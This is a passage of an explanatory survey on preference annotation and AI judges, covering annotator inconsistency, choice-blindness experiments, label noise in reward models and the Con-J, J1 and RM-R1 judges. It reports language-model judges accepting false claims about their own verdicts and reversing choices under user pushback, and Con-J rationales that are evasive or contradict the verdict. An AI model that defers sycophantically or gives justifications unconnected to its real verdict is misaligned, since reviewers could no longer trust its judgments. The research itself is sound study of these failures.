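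Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in PRISM, a public data set in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

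In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the two exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the annotator constructed while answering. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. This breakdown depends heavily on their judgement of the content. For example, they count a changing score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people so little to have an opinion about. Some scores may also have changed because PRISM participants usually rated several responses to the same prompt, so a greeting could have received 50 next to a better response and 100 next to a worse one.

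PluriHarms found similar inconsistency when 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 out of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. When two prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering by consistency may favour severe annotators over discerning ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is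 clearly better.

### Reasons for the rejected response

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the face-swapping experiment to test whether annotators remember their choice when asked to explain it. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

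Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

Wu used language models, with manual checks, to work out which response each justification was about:

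| What the justification described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |
| The swap itself (an objection) | 18 | 9% |

So the 91% figure overstates how often people defended the wrong response. About a fifth of the justifications clearly defended it, while more than a third still fitted the original choice. Nine participants who had never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire, much as people did in the photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues.

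Wu argues that it makes no difference to a developer whether participants noticed the swap if they didn't say so, because annotation systems record labels and not suspicions. But the participants made their choices before the swap, so an ordinary system would have stored the right labels. The experiment is better evidence about annotators' reasons than about their labels. A developer who read the reasons to catch mix-ups would miss most of the mix-ups, and a third of the reasons are too vague to check.

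Two features of the study probably made the swaps easier to miss. The justification page showed only one response, whereas professional annotators can often see both throughout. Participants also agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of their preferences may have been weak. An easy precaution would be to keep both responses on the screen and mark the chosen one.

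Wu then tried a version of the swap on 15 language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs and gave reasons for its choices. Wu replied as if the model had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could have caught the mistake by checking their original reasons, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give a choice without reasons, acceptance rose sharply in some of them, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1, but six models still nearly always corrected the mistake.

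Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Reconsidering is sometimes right, but a judge that changes its choice this often provides no independent opinion once a person has revealed theirs.

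### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment measured how much wrong labels reduce a reward model's accuracy. Wu reversed a random share of about 160,000 HH-RLHF labels and trained two small scalar reward models on them, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs with unreversed labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 2.5 points at 20%, by 4.5 at 30% and by 17.4 at 50%, where the labels no longer contain any information.

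Simple arithmetic explains why accuracy holds up so well. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer Answer 1 and someone reverses a random share $s$ of the labels, the share of labels that favour Answer 1 becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, most labels still favour the same answer. If 80% of annotators prefer Answer 1, then 74% of the labels favour it after 10% have changed, and 62% after 30% have. A reward model that fits these labels still scores Answer 1 higher, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 after 10% have changed and to 0.49 after 30% have.

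Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it hides most of this loss. Wu found that the average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model also came to depend more on superficial features. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

To see whether this matters in use, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on clean labels. The more of a reward model's training labels Wu reversed, the less its picks improved on a random choice. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model's own scores for them kept rising as it chose from more candidates. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but some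 rise is unavoidable, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This would be a serious problem if people lose track of their choices mainly on close pairs, as Wu suggests. The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the AI judges, not the human annotators. Wu also used a rough measure of weak preference, counting a judge's preference as weak if it disagreed with the original human label.

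None of this tells a developer how many labels are wrong in practice. Showing annotators some pairs twice is a fairly cheap way to estimate it. If an annotator picks the wrong response with probability $e$, independently each time, then two answers to the same pair disagree with probability

$$d = 2e(1-e).$$

An error rate of 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point in Wu's experiment, but it would make 18% of repeated answers disagree. With 100 repeats, a developer would measure this rate to within about 8 percentage points.

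Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using small sets of repeated items to check annotators' consistency, though nobody has established how many are enough. The repeats need to be far enough apart that people don't just remember their first answer. They can't reveal a consistent bias, since someone who always picks the longer response would give the same answer each time. They also miss differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still be consistent.

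### What people say they want and what they reward

A stable preference may still have little to do with the reasons people give for it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset to compare what people said they wanted with what they rewarded. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, and usually saw several answers to the same prompt.

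Ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey hadn't mentioned. Among answers to the same prompt, and controlling for which model wrote them, answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so people weren't necessarily rewarding length for its own sake.

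Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. They first used simple text features, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factual content. On average, people who cared more about a quality did not detectably reward its stand-in more. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of each model. People who prioritised a quality did give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. Stated priorities were therefore informative about which impressions people rewarded, but gave little information about which features of a text had created those impressions.

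People's written feedback predicted how much weight they gave to length in their ratings, but their rankings of the seven qualities did not. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations. Such feedback would still have been of limited use for personalising a chatbot, because it improved predictions of which responses people would prefer by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's preferences. The researchers' program found only about a fifth of the requests about length, so it may have missed part of the signal.

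After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings closely followed how good they thought the response was on that quality, and had little relation to the features the researchers had measured. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people did report their own weights accurately, but they read each attribute from a table. The PRISM participants had no figure for factuality, so they had to form an impression of it, and they tended to perceive longer answers as more factual.

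A language model classified 61% of the written justifications in the HelpSteer2 data as discussing correctness and only 6% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but the stockings study showed that people can leave out influences they haven't noticed when they explain their choices.

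The effect of length on annotators' preferences has to be measured directly. Wang and colleagues trained one HelpSteer3 reward model on English-language data and another on multilingual data. When both answers were short, the English model picked the better one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the worse answer was long and the better one short, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. The two groups of annotators had followed largely the same written procedure, so reading the procedure would not have revealed this difference.

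Reasons can also be stable without being correct. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to identify which of four annotators had given a label and explanation. The annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, not which response they preferred. The program was right about 57% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples.

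Some of the habits behind this were matters of style, such as how long the explanations were and how often they used words like "might". A developer with enough of an annotator's explanations could probably learn that annotator's habits or spot a sudden change in them. But an annotator who always writes that the chosen answer is more accurate would be easy to recognise, and might still be choosing answers by their length.

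### Whether to ask for reasons, and when

The best argument for collecting annotators' reasons is that people can inspect them later and compare them with a judge's. Writing reasons may also improve the labels, but this is much less clear. All HelpSteer3 annotators had to write reasons, so there is no comparison group, and Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in their data to recruitment, quality control and filtering.

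The HelpSteer2 project did test whether reasons help a model learn. The researchers trained one judge to produce only the annotators' choices and another to write out their justifications first. They then tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks which of two responses is better:

| RewardBench category | Choices only | Choices with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.0 | 82.2 |
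| Safety | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Average | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Including reasons lowered the average score, mostly because of mathematics and code. It raised the score on Chat-Hard, where the task is to tell a great answer from a good one, and which the researchers consider closest to their training data. Using up to three people's reasons per pair also worked better than using one. Human reasons may therefore still be useful for training. The test covered only about 6,600 tasks, and the annotators wrote their reasons in an open text box. The researchers say that more structured reasons might give a different result.

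No one has yet tested whether writing reasons makes annotators more accurate, though the experiment would be simple. A developer could randomly assign annotators to write reasons or not, give them pairs where the better answer is known, and compare how often each group picks it. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to ask for reasons on only a sample of pairs and use the time saved to collect more labels.

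It also matters when annotators are asked for their reasons. Asking after the choice can't change the label, but it invites people to justify whatever they picked. Asking beforehand may make them look more carefully, and Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. But analysing reasons first might push them towards the option that is easier to praise, as in the poster experiment.

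Whether people should choose or explain first probably depends on the task. Someone comparing the two answers to the prism problem should do the division before choosing, while someone comparing two poems might do better to choose first. A developer could let people revise their choice after explaining it and store both versions, which would show how often explaining changes the label. None of these studies compares the orders on preference labels.

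### Free text, tick boxes and strength ratings

Free text lets annotators raise things that the designers of a form didn't think of. The PRISM survey had no question about length, but respondents brought it up. However, free text is hard to process, and annotators can easily write uninformative answers, as the many vague justifications in Wu's study show.

Tick boxes are easier to count than free text, and some can be verified. If an annotator ticks "contains incorrect information" for Answer 2, a reviewer knows what to look for, and would find the mistake faster if the form also asked for the incorrect sentence. But a list can only cover the reasons its designers expected, and a long one might make people judge the options as more alike, as Wilson and Schooler found. HelpSteer3 combines tick boxes with free text, which seems a reasonable compromise, although it did not test the combination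 against either one alone.

The evidence for strength ratings is better. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using them in HelpSteer2. Let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and let $\Delta$ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

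The margin version trains the model to separate the scores by more when the preference is strong, while the scaled version gives strong preferences more weight in training. The margin version can penalise a model heavily even when it ranks a pair correctly. For example, if an annotator says "much better" and the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

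On RewardBench, ordinary training and the margin version both scored 91.5, while the scaled version scored 92.7. The lack of improvement from the margin fits the Llama team's decision to drop its own. The scaled version's advantage is small and may be partly luck, because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the best version of each model.

Different groups of annotators may also use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3, one contractor's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while the ratings from another's clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, or that the second group's prompts were easier. If training explains the difference, "much better" doesn't mean the same thing in both groups.

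Neither project let annotators record a tie. The HelpSteer2 researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Yet some annotators used the text box to say that the responses were equally good. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right about non-attitudes, a "no preference" button would keep some answers that reflect no real preference out of the data. It would also let tired annotators avoid difficult decisions, and these studies don't show which effect is larger.

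### Letting a judge draft the reasons

A generative judge could draft the reasons for the annotator to accept or edit. This would save annotators most of the writing, and the drafts would probably be more specific than "Good response. I like it". It would also help people who can recognise a good reason but can't put one into words.

If the judge drafts the reasons, annotators may accept ones that aren't their own. In Wu's experiment, people made up justifications for a response they had rejected, and a fluent draft would save them the effort of doing so. The data would then appear to contain human reasons but would mostly contain the judge's, so anyone who later used them to test the judge would be comparing it with itself. NVIDIA avoids this problem by forbidding annotators to copy AI-generated text.

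None of these studies tests drafted reasons, but their results suggest some precautions. Annotators should choose before they see a draft, so that it can't influence the label. The judge should write its draft without knowing their choice, because Wu's models readily deferred to an opinion. Developers could also plant plainly wrong drafts, such as one that praises Answer 2 for its correct arithmetic, and count how many annotators accept them.

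## Training a judge that explains its verdicts

A judge can learn to explain its verdicts even if people supply only labels. An ordinary chat model can already compare two answers and write a rationale, though not very accurately. Developers can therefore collect many of its attempts and sort them by whether the verdict matches the human label.

Ye and colleagues trained the judge from the prism example this way and called it Con-J, short for contrastive judgments. They started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their data were about 120,000 labelled pairs of answers to creative writing requests, 50,000 for mathematics and 50,000 for code. One person labelled each pair and a second checked the label. Training used no reasons from either person.

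### From eight judgments to training pairs

For each labelled pair, the untrained model writes eight judgments, each with a rationale followed by a verdict. The instructions are the same every time, but random sampling makes the judgments differ. A program marks a judgment positive if its verdict matches the human label, and negative if it picks the other answer or names no winner.

Suppose that, on the prism problem, the judge picks Answer 1 in five judgments, picks Answer 2 in two, and hits the length limit before reaching a verdict in one. The label favours Answer 1, so five judgments are positive and three are negative. The algorithm in the paper pairs every positive judgment with every negative one, making 5 × 3 = 15 training pairs. The unfinished judgment counts as negative because when Ye and colleagues did not count such judgments as negative, the judge's texts kept getting longer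 during training.

This sorting produces no pairs if all eight judgments agree, since eight right verdicts and no wrong ones give 8 × 0 = 0. Ye and colleagues therefore added hint-driven sampling, in which they tell the model which answer is better and ask it to explain why. One prompt names Answer 1 as better and another names Answer 2. The two resulting judgments form another pair, with the defence of Answer 1 as the positive one. The algorithm adds such a pair for every question, whether or not the eight judgments agreed, so the prism problem has 16 pairs in total.

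The paper is inconsistent about these numbers. Its text gives a maximum of four pairs from eight judgments, which is right if each judgment is used in only one pair, but pairing each of four positive judgments with each of four negative ones gives 16. The choice affects which questions dominate training. With all 16 pairs plus the hinted pair, a question on which the model's judgments split evenly contributes 17 pairs, while one on which they all agree contributes one. If each judgment were used in only one pair, the evenly split question would contribute five.

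### What the loss rewards

Con-J learns from these pairs by DPO, with judgments in place of chatbot answers. Let $p$ be the ordinary instructions with the question and both answers, $j^+$ a positive judgment and $j^-$ a negative one. As before, $h$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of a text above its starting value. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(p,\,j^+,\,j^-)} \log \sigma\big(h(j^+) - h(j^-)\big)\; -\; \alpha \sum_{(p,\,j^+)} \log \pi(j^+ \mid p).$$

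The second term rewards the model for imitating the positive judgments. Without it, DPO can lower the probability of both judgments, as long as it lowers that of the negative one more. Ye and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one millionth in the first version of the paper.

The label contains no information about reasons, yet the loss covers the whole text of a judgment. If one of the five positive judgments praises Answer 1 for its tidy layout, training makes that remark more likely along with the verdict. The method probably still works because it contrasts positive judgments with negative ones. The model can praise the layout of either answer, so over thousands of pairs such remarks should appear in both kinds of judgment and roughly cancel out. A correctly spotted miscalculation should appear mostly in the positive judgments.

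Imitation trains a judge only on correct judgments, with no incorrect ones to cancel out the wording that both share. Ye and colleagues give the example of two judgments, one that finds logical errors in Answer 1 and picks Answer 2, and one that does the reverse. Each can be right for a different question. A model that only imitates them may learn their shared wording but not how to tell which answer has the errors.

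The loss also leaves the judge some freedom that matters to a reviewer. A judgment consists of a rationale $r$ and then a verdict $v$, so its log-probability splits in two:

$$\log \pi(j \mid p) = \log \pi(r \mid p) + \log \pi(v \mid r, p).$$

DPO uses only the sum of the log-probabilities of the reasons and the verdict, so the judge can lower its loss either by writing better reasons or by getting better at the verdict regardless of the reasons.

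### Arguing for an answer chosen in advance

Hint-driven sampling trains the judge to justify a verdict that someone else has supplied. The hinted prompt shows the output format with the verdict filled in. If the model's reply doesn't fit the format, the researchers prompt it again for the reasons alone and insert them beside the verdict. The training text omits the hint, so the reasons appear to have led to the verdict.

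This matters most when all eight sampled judgments are wrong. The only positive example is then a rationale for a verdict that the model never reached. That rationale may be good, because someone who knows that 5 is the wrong height will look for the mistake in Answer 2 and probably find it. But the model may also miss the mistake and write something that only sounds like a reason. The filter can't distinguish the two cases, because it checks only the verdict.

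A wrong label can train the judge to defend the wrong answer. One example in the paper by Ye and colleagues is a question about the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Answer 1 is 13 July and Answer 2 is 12 July. Con-J chose Answer 1, which is correct, but the paper marks the choice as incorrect. In training, a label like that would turn every correct judgment into a negative example. The hint would then prompt the model to explain why 12 July is better, and the loss would reinforce that explanation.

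Hints improve the judge's accuracy a great deal compared with the variants without them. This is evidence that the hinted judgments teach the judge to pick the right answer more often, but it is weaker evidence about the reasons those judgments give.

### How accurate Con-J became

Ye and colleagues compared Con-J with scalar reward models trained on the same labels, and with versions of Con-J that lacked one ingredient. These are the results as of 2024, as the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label:

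| Judge | Creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained on these data | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Scalar model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Con-J before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Con-J, imitation only (no DPO) | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J, no hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J, no imitation term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J, verdicts without rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
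| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Training the model to imitate correct judgments barely improved it, so nearly all the progress came from contrasting correct judgments with incorrect ones. Con-J's lead over the scalar model is statistically significant only for creative writing. On mathematics and code the two are about equally accurate, but Con-J is still useful for human supervision because it also gives a rationale.

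The version that gave verdicts without rationales was just as accurate as the full one. Writing rationales therefore did not make Con-J more accurate, and its lead over the scalar model must come from something else, perhaps from keeping the language model's ordinary text prediction instead of adding a scoring layer. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in their data often already contain the reasoning steps, so a judge gains little from writing out its own. Whatever the cause, a reviewer can't assume that Con-J needed the rationale to reach the verdict.

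### Better reasons that agree less with the verdict

To see how the rationales changed during training, Ye and colleagues saved six versions of the mathematics judge, trained on between 2,000 and 64,000 pairs of judgments. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency, meaning whether the rationale favoured the same answer as the verdict. The researchers left out questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label.

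As the verdicts became more accurate, the rationales became more correct but agreed less often with the verdicts. In one question from the paper, soldiers building a 2,000-metre line average 350 metres a day for three days, and the task is to find the daily average they need for the remaining two. They have $2000 - 3 \times 350 = 950$ metres left, so the answer is 475. Answer 1 subtracts incorrectly and gets 700, while Answer 2 gets 475. Con-J rightly chose Answer 2, but its rationale never mentions the subtraction error. It calls Answer 1 "straightforward and accurate" and credits Answer 2 with a slightly simplified expression and a correct result.

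A reviewer who trusted this rationale might overturn a correct label. In a coding example, however, the rationale was more accurate than the verdict. The task was to reverse a list and put its entries in lower case. The rationale correctly described Answer 2 as doing both, but the verdict favored Answer 1, which did each step separately and never combined them. A mismatch between rationale and verdict therefore suggests an error but doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Where GPT-4o gave a low consistency score, Con-J's verdicts were right 59.9% of the time, against 85.0% overall. Reversing all the low-scoring verdicts would lower their accuracy to 40.1%.

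Ye and colleagues suspect that labels train the verdict more than the reasoning, because a label is only about the verdict. The loss is consistent with this, since a better verdict alone can lower the loss. Con-J's rationales also tend to be evasive when the model can't identify the better answer. Some list a weakness of each answer, and others praise "the answer" without specifying which one.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Six graduate students scored rationales for 100 mathematics problems, with three students on each problem. Average correctness clearly improved, from 2.95 before training to 3.47 after it. Consistency fell from 2.91 to 2.87, a change small enough on a three-point scale that it could easily be chance. The students agreed well with one another, at 0.79 for correctness and 0.85 for consistency, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o agreed with them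 less, at 0.44 and 0.65.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the students, giving the higher score whenever they disagreed about consistency. The exact instructions mattered too. Ye and colleagues at first asked GPT-4o about the "emotional tone" of the reasons and gave the soldiers rationale a consistency of 1, while the published version asks about sentiment or attitude and gives it a 2.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the rationales helped a weaker judge, the untrained model. It chose more accurately after seeing them, and rationales from better-trained versions helped it more. But a rationale usually reveals which answer its writer preferred, so the weak judge could have followed that preference without checking the reason. The experiment shows that Con-J's rationales pass on good verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that the reasons in them are good. In a pilot, training only on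 highly rated rationales gave 67.6% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for poorly rated ones, so supervising the rationale itself may be worthwhile.

### Do rationales dilute bias?

Ye and colleagues argue that rationales make a judge less likely than a scalar model to pick up accidental patterns in its labels, such as a liking for long answers. Their starting point is that a judge with rationales reaches its verdict through them:

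$$P(v \mid p) = \sum_{r} P(v \mid r, p)\, P(r \mid p).$$

A judge that explains its verdicts must be trained on the rationales as well as the verdicts. Ye and colleagues reason that bias in the labels then spreads over both, so less of it directly affects the verdicts.

The formula alone can't establish this, because it holds for every judge that writes a rationale first, including a completely biased one. Suppose the labels always favour the longer answer. The filter then keeps judgments that choose the longer answer, and many of their rationales will call it thorough. A judge trained on them could learn to call long answers thorough and then choose whichever answer it has called thorough, which would leave the bias as strong as before. For the argument to work, the model must also be unlikely to write bad reasons, which depends on its earlier training and has to be tested.

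Ye and colleagues tested how biased training data affects judges, using mathematics pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. They planted a bias in a share $\gamma$ of the training data. For the length bias, they added a GPT-4o summary of the preferred answer to the end of that answer, which made it longer without adding anything new. For the format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer in everyday language and the rejected one in formal mathematical language. They left one test set unchanged and reversed the bias in another, so that a judge relying on the bias would choose the wrong answer.

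Con-J did better than the scalar model when trained on biased data. On the reversed test set it also clearly beat the version without rationales once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.2 for format or 0.33 for length. On the unmodified test set, the versions with and without rationales had similar averages, but the averages hide a large difference. With the length bias in all the training data ($\gamma = 1$), their accuracy was:

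| Judge | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer not longer |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Con-J without rationales | 83.0% | 47.1% |

When length no longer indicated the right answer, the judge trained without rationales lost 36 points of accuracy, while Con-J lost only 9. Training with rationales therefore made the judge much less dependent on length but no more accurate overall, because Con-J's losses on one kind of pair cancelled its gains on the other.

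Much of Con-J's resistance to bad labels seems to come from knowledge it had before it saw any. Ye and colleagues found that, with a third of the data carrying the format bias, the untrained model was already right on 85.6% of the questions that Con-J got right and the scalar model got wrong. It was right on only 49.8% of those that the scalar model got right and Con-J got wrong. Con-J also learned from the biased data, and beat the untrained model on the unmodified test for format when $\gamma$ was at most 0.67.

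This fits their other argument, that a generative judge stays closer to its starting model, better than it fits the idea that rationales dilute bias. Such a judge will be less affected by careless human labels, but it may also be less affected by deliberate ones that express values different from the starting model's. Ye and colleagues mention this problem and leave it to future work. Staying close to the starting model also would not help against a bias that model already had.

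### Con-J on later benchmarks

Ye and colleagues also released a public version of Con-J, trained on a collection of 80,000 preference pairs from the company Skywork. In September 2024 it ranked first on RewardBench among models of up to 7 billion parameters. Newer judges have since passed it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, tested it beside their own judge on four benchmarks:

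| Model, about 7 billion parameters | RewardBench | RMB | JudgeBench | JudgerBenchV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model | 79.7 | 69.0 | 23.2 | 57.1 |
| Con-J | 87.1 | 71.5 | 38.1 | 52.4 |
| RISE-Judge | 88.2 | 72.6 | 40.5 | 46.1 |
| CompassJudger-2 | 91.0 | 73.9 | 63.1 | 60.5 |

Con-J is still close to the others on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in a range of realistic situations, but it falls well behind on JudgeBench. As *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) explains, JudgeBench uses difficult pairs of answers from strong models and puts factual and logical correctness above taste. Under the usual scoring, a judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%.

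CompassJudger-2 was trained on judgments of answers to knowledge and mathematics tests, which may explain part of its lead on JudgeBench. JudgerBenchV2 treats the majority verdict of three large AI models as correct, so a low score there means disagreement with those models, but not necessarily with people.

Small differences between such tables mean little. *S2J* (2025) reports 84.9 for CompassJudger-2 on RewardBench, six points below the figure CompassJudger-2's developers report. The older benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good judges. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has harder questions, and models score much lower on it than on the original. A high score doesn't guarantee a useful judge either. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues describe a notable gap between generative judges' benchmark results and how well they work as a reward source in reinforcement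 learning.

The public Con-J was trained on an early release of the Skywork collection, which may have let it learn a shortcut. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *RM-R1* that in about 30% of a later release, every rejected response contained a formatting marker for the start of a chat turn and no accepted response did. A judge trained on such data could learn to look for the marker and ignore the content. Con-J's results on the three commercial data sets don't depend on the Skywork data.

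### Adding rationales to the preference data

Some researchers put rationales into the preference data and train the chatbot on them directly, with no separate judge. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, gave a language model each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and asked it to explain the preference. They then added a term for the explanation $r$ to the DPO loss:

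$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big) + \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the explanation (not the share of biased data, as above). The chatbot learns to prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ and also to explain the preference when told what it is. In the experiments, this method matched ordinary DPO with as little as a third of the data. With equal data, its win rate against the model before preference training was 8 to 9% higher than DPO's. The chatbot was also less long-winded, and even explanations from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer helped.

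In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 test, by contrast, adding people's written reasons lowered a judge's average score. The results don't contradict each other, because one project trained a chatbot and the other a judge, and machine-written reasons are more uniform and easier to imitate than people's.

However, these rationales give a reviewer little help in telling right labels from wrong ones, because the model that wrote them was always told which response was preferred and justified wrong labels as well as right ones. Just and colleagues also analyse mathematically when rationales save data, assuming that the preference can nearly be read off the rationale and that the rationale contains little else. If both assumptions held perfectly, the rationale would only restate the label. A false reason that clearly names the winner would meet these conditions as well as a true one.

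The order of the verdict and the rationale can produce a similar problem in a judge. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give a one-word verdict and then write a rationale. They found that including rationales in training helped the model pick out its own best answers. But because the verdict comes first, the rationale it writes can't have influenced the verdict. Con-J writes the rationale first, so its rationale could influence the verdict.

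### Judges that learn to reason first

Since 2025, several groups have trained judges by reinforcement learning. The judge writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict and receives a reward that depends only on whether the verdict is right. It learns from new judgments that it produces as it improves, whereas Con-J learns from a fixed collection that the model wrote before training.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several judgments of the same pair. If $R_i$ is the reward for judgment $i$, its advantage is

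$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely. Take the eight prism judgments again, with a reward of 1 for the five right verdicts and 0 for the other three. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the pair. That is the gap hints fill in Con-J. Reinforcement learning can leave it open, because the judge may disagree with itself on other pairs, or on the same pair later in training.

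Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges without human preference labels. They made 22,000 pairs of answers in which they already knew the better one. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was incorrect. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, a model distorted the request, and its answer to the distorted version served as the worse answer to the original. The trained judges typically listed criteria, wrote a reference answer and rechecked the two responses against it.

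On the same data, J1 mostly did better than an earlier judge trained with DPO. With 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 85.7 against the earlier judge's 83.0 on RewardBench, and 42.0 against 30.2 on the GPT-4o part of JudgeBench. With 70 billion parameters, J1 scored slightly lower on RewardBench (93.3 against 93.8) but higher on the same part of JudgeBench (60.0 against 56.6).

Training mainly improved the judge's ability to recognise correct answers. The larger model's score rose from 65.7 to 72.9 on a test of correctness, but only from 65.9 to 66.3 on a test of which chatbot answers real users had preferred. This is to be expected, because the training pairs contain wrong and off-target answers but no disagreements of taste. The method is therefore a poor substitute for human labels when the goal is to learn what people like.

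J1 also shows that long reasoning does not remove the influence of answer order. The larger judge reasoned its way to opposite verdicts on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the researchers swapped the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the smaller judge only when it was right in both orders, which cut reversals from 36.8% to 28.7% on the correctness test but only from 27.7% to 26.0% on JudgeBench. Having the judge score one answer at a time avoids the problem but produces some ties.

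RM-R1, the judge from Chen and colleagues, follows a more definite procedure, which starts by classifying the request as a reasoning task or ordinary chat. It solves a reasoning task itself and checks both answers against its solution, while for chat it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. On the prism problem, it would calculate a height of 6 before considering either answer, so a reviewer would have a specific claim to check.

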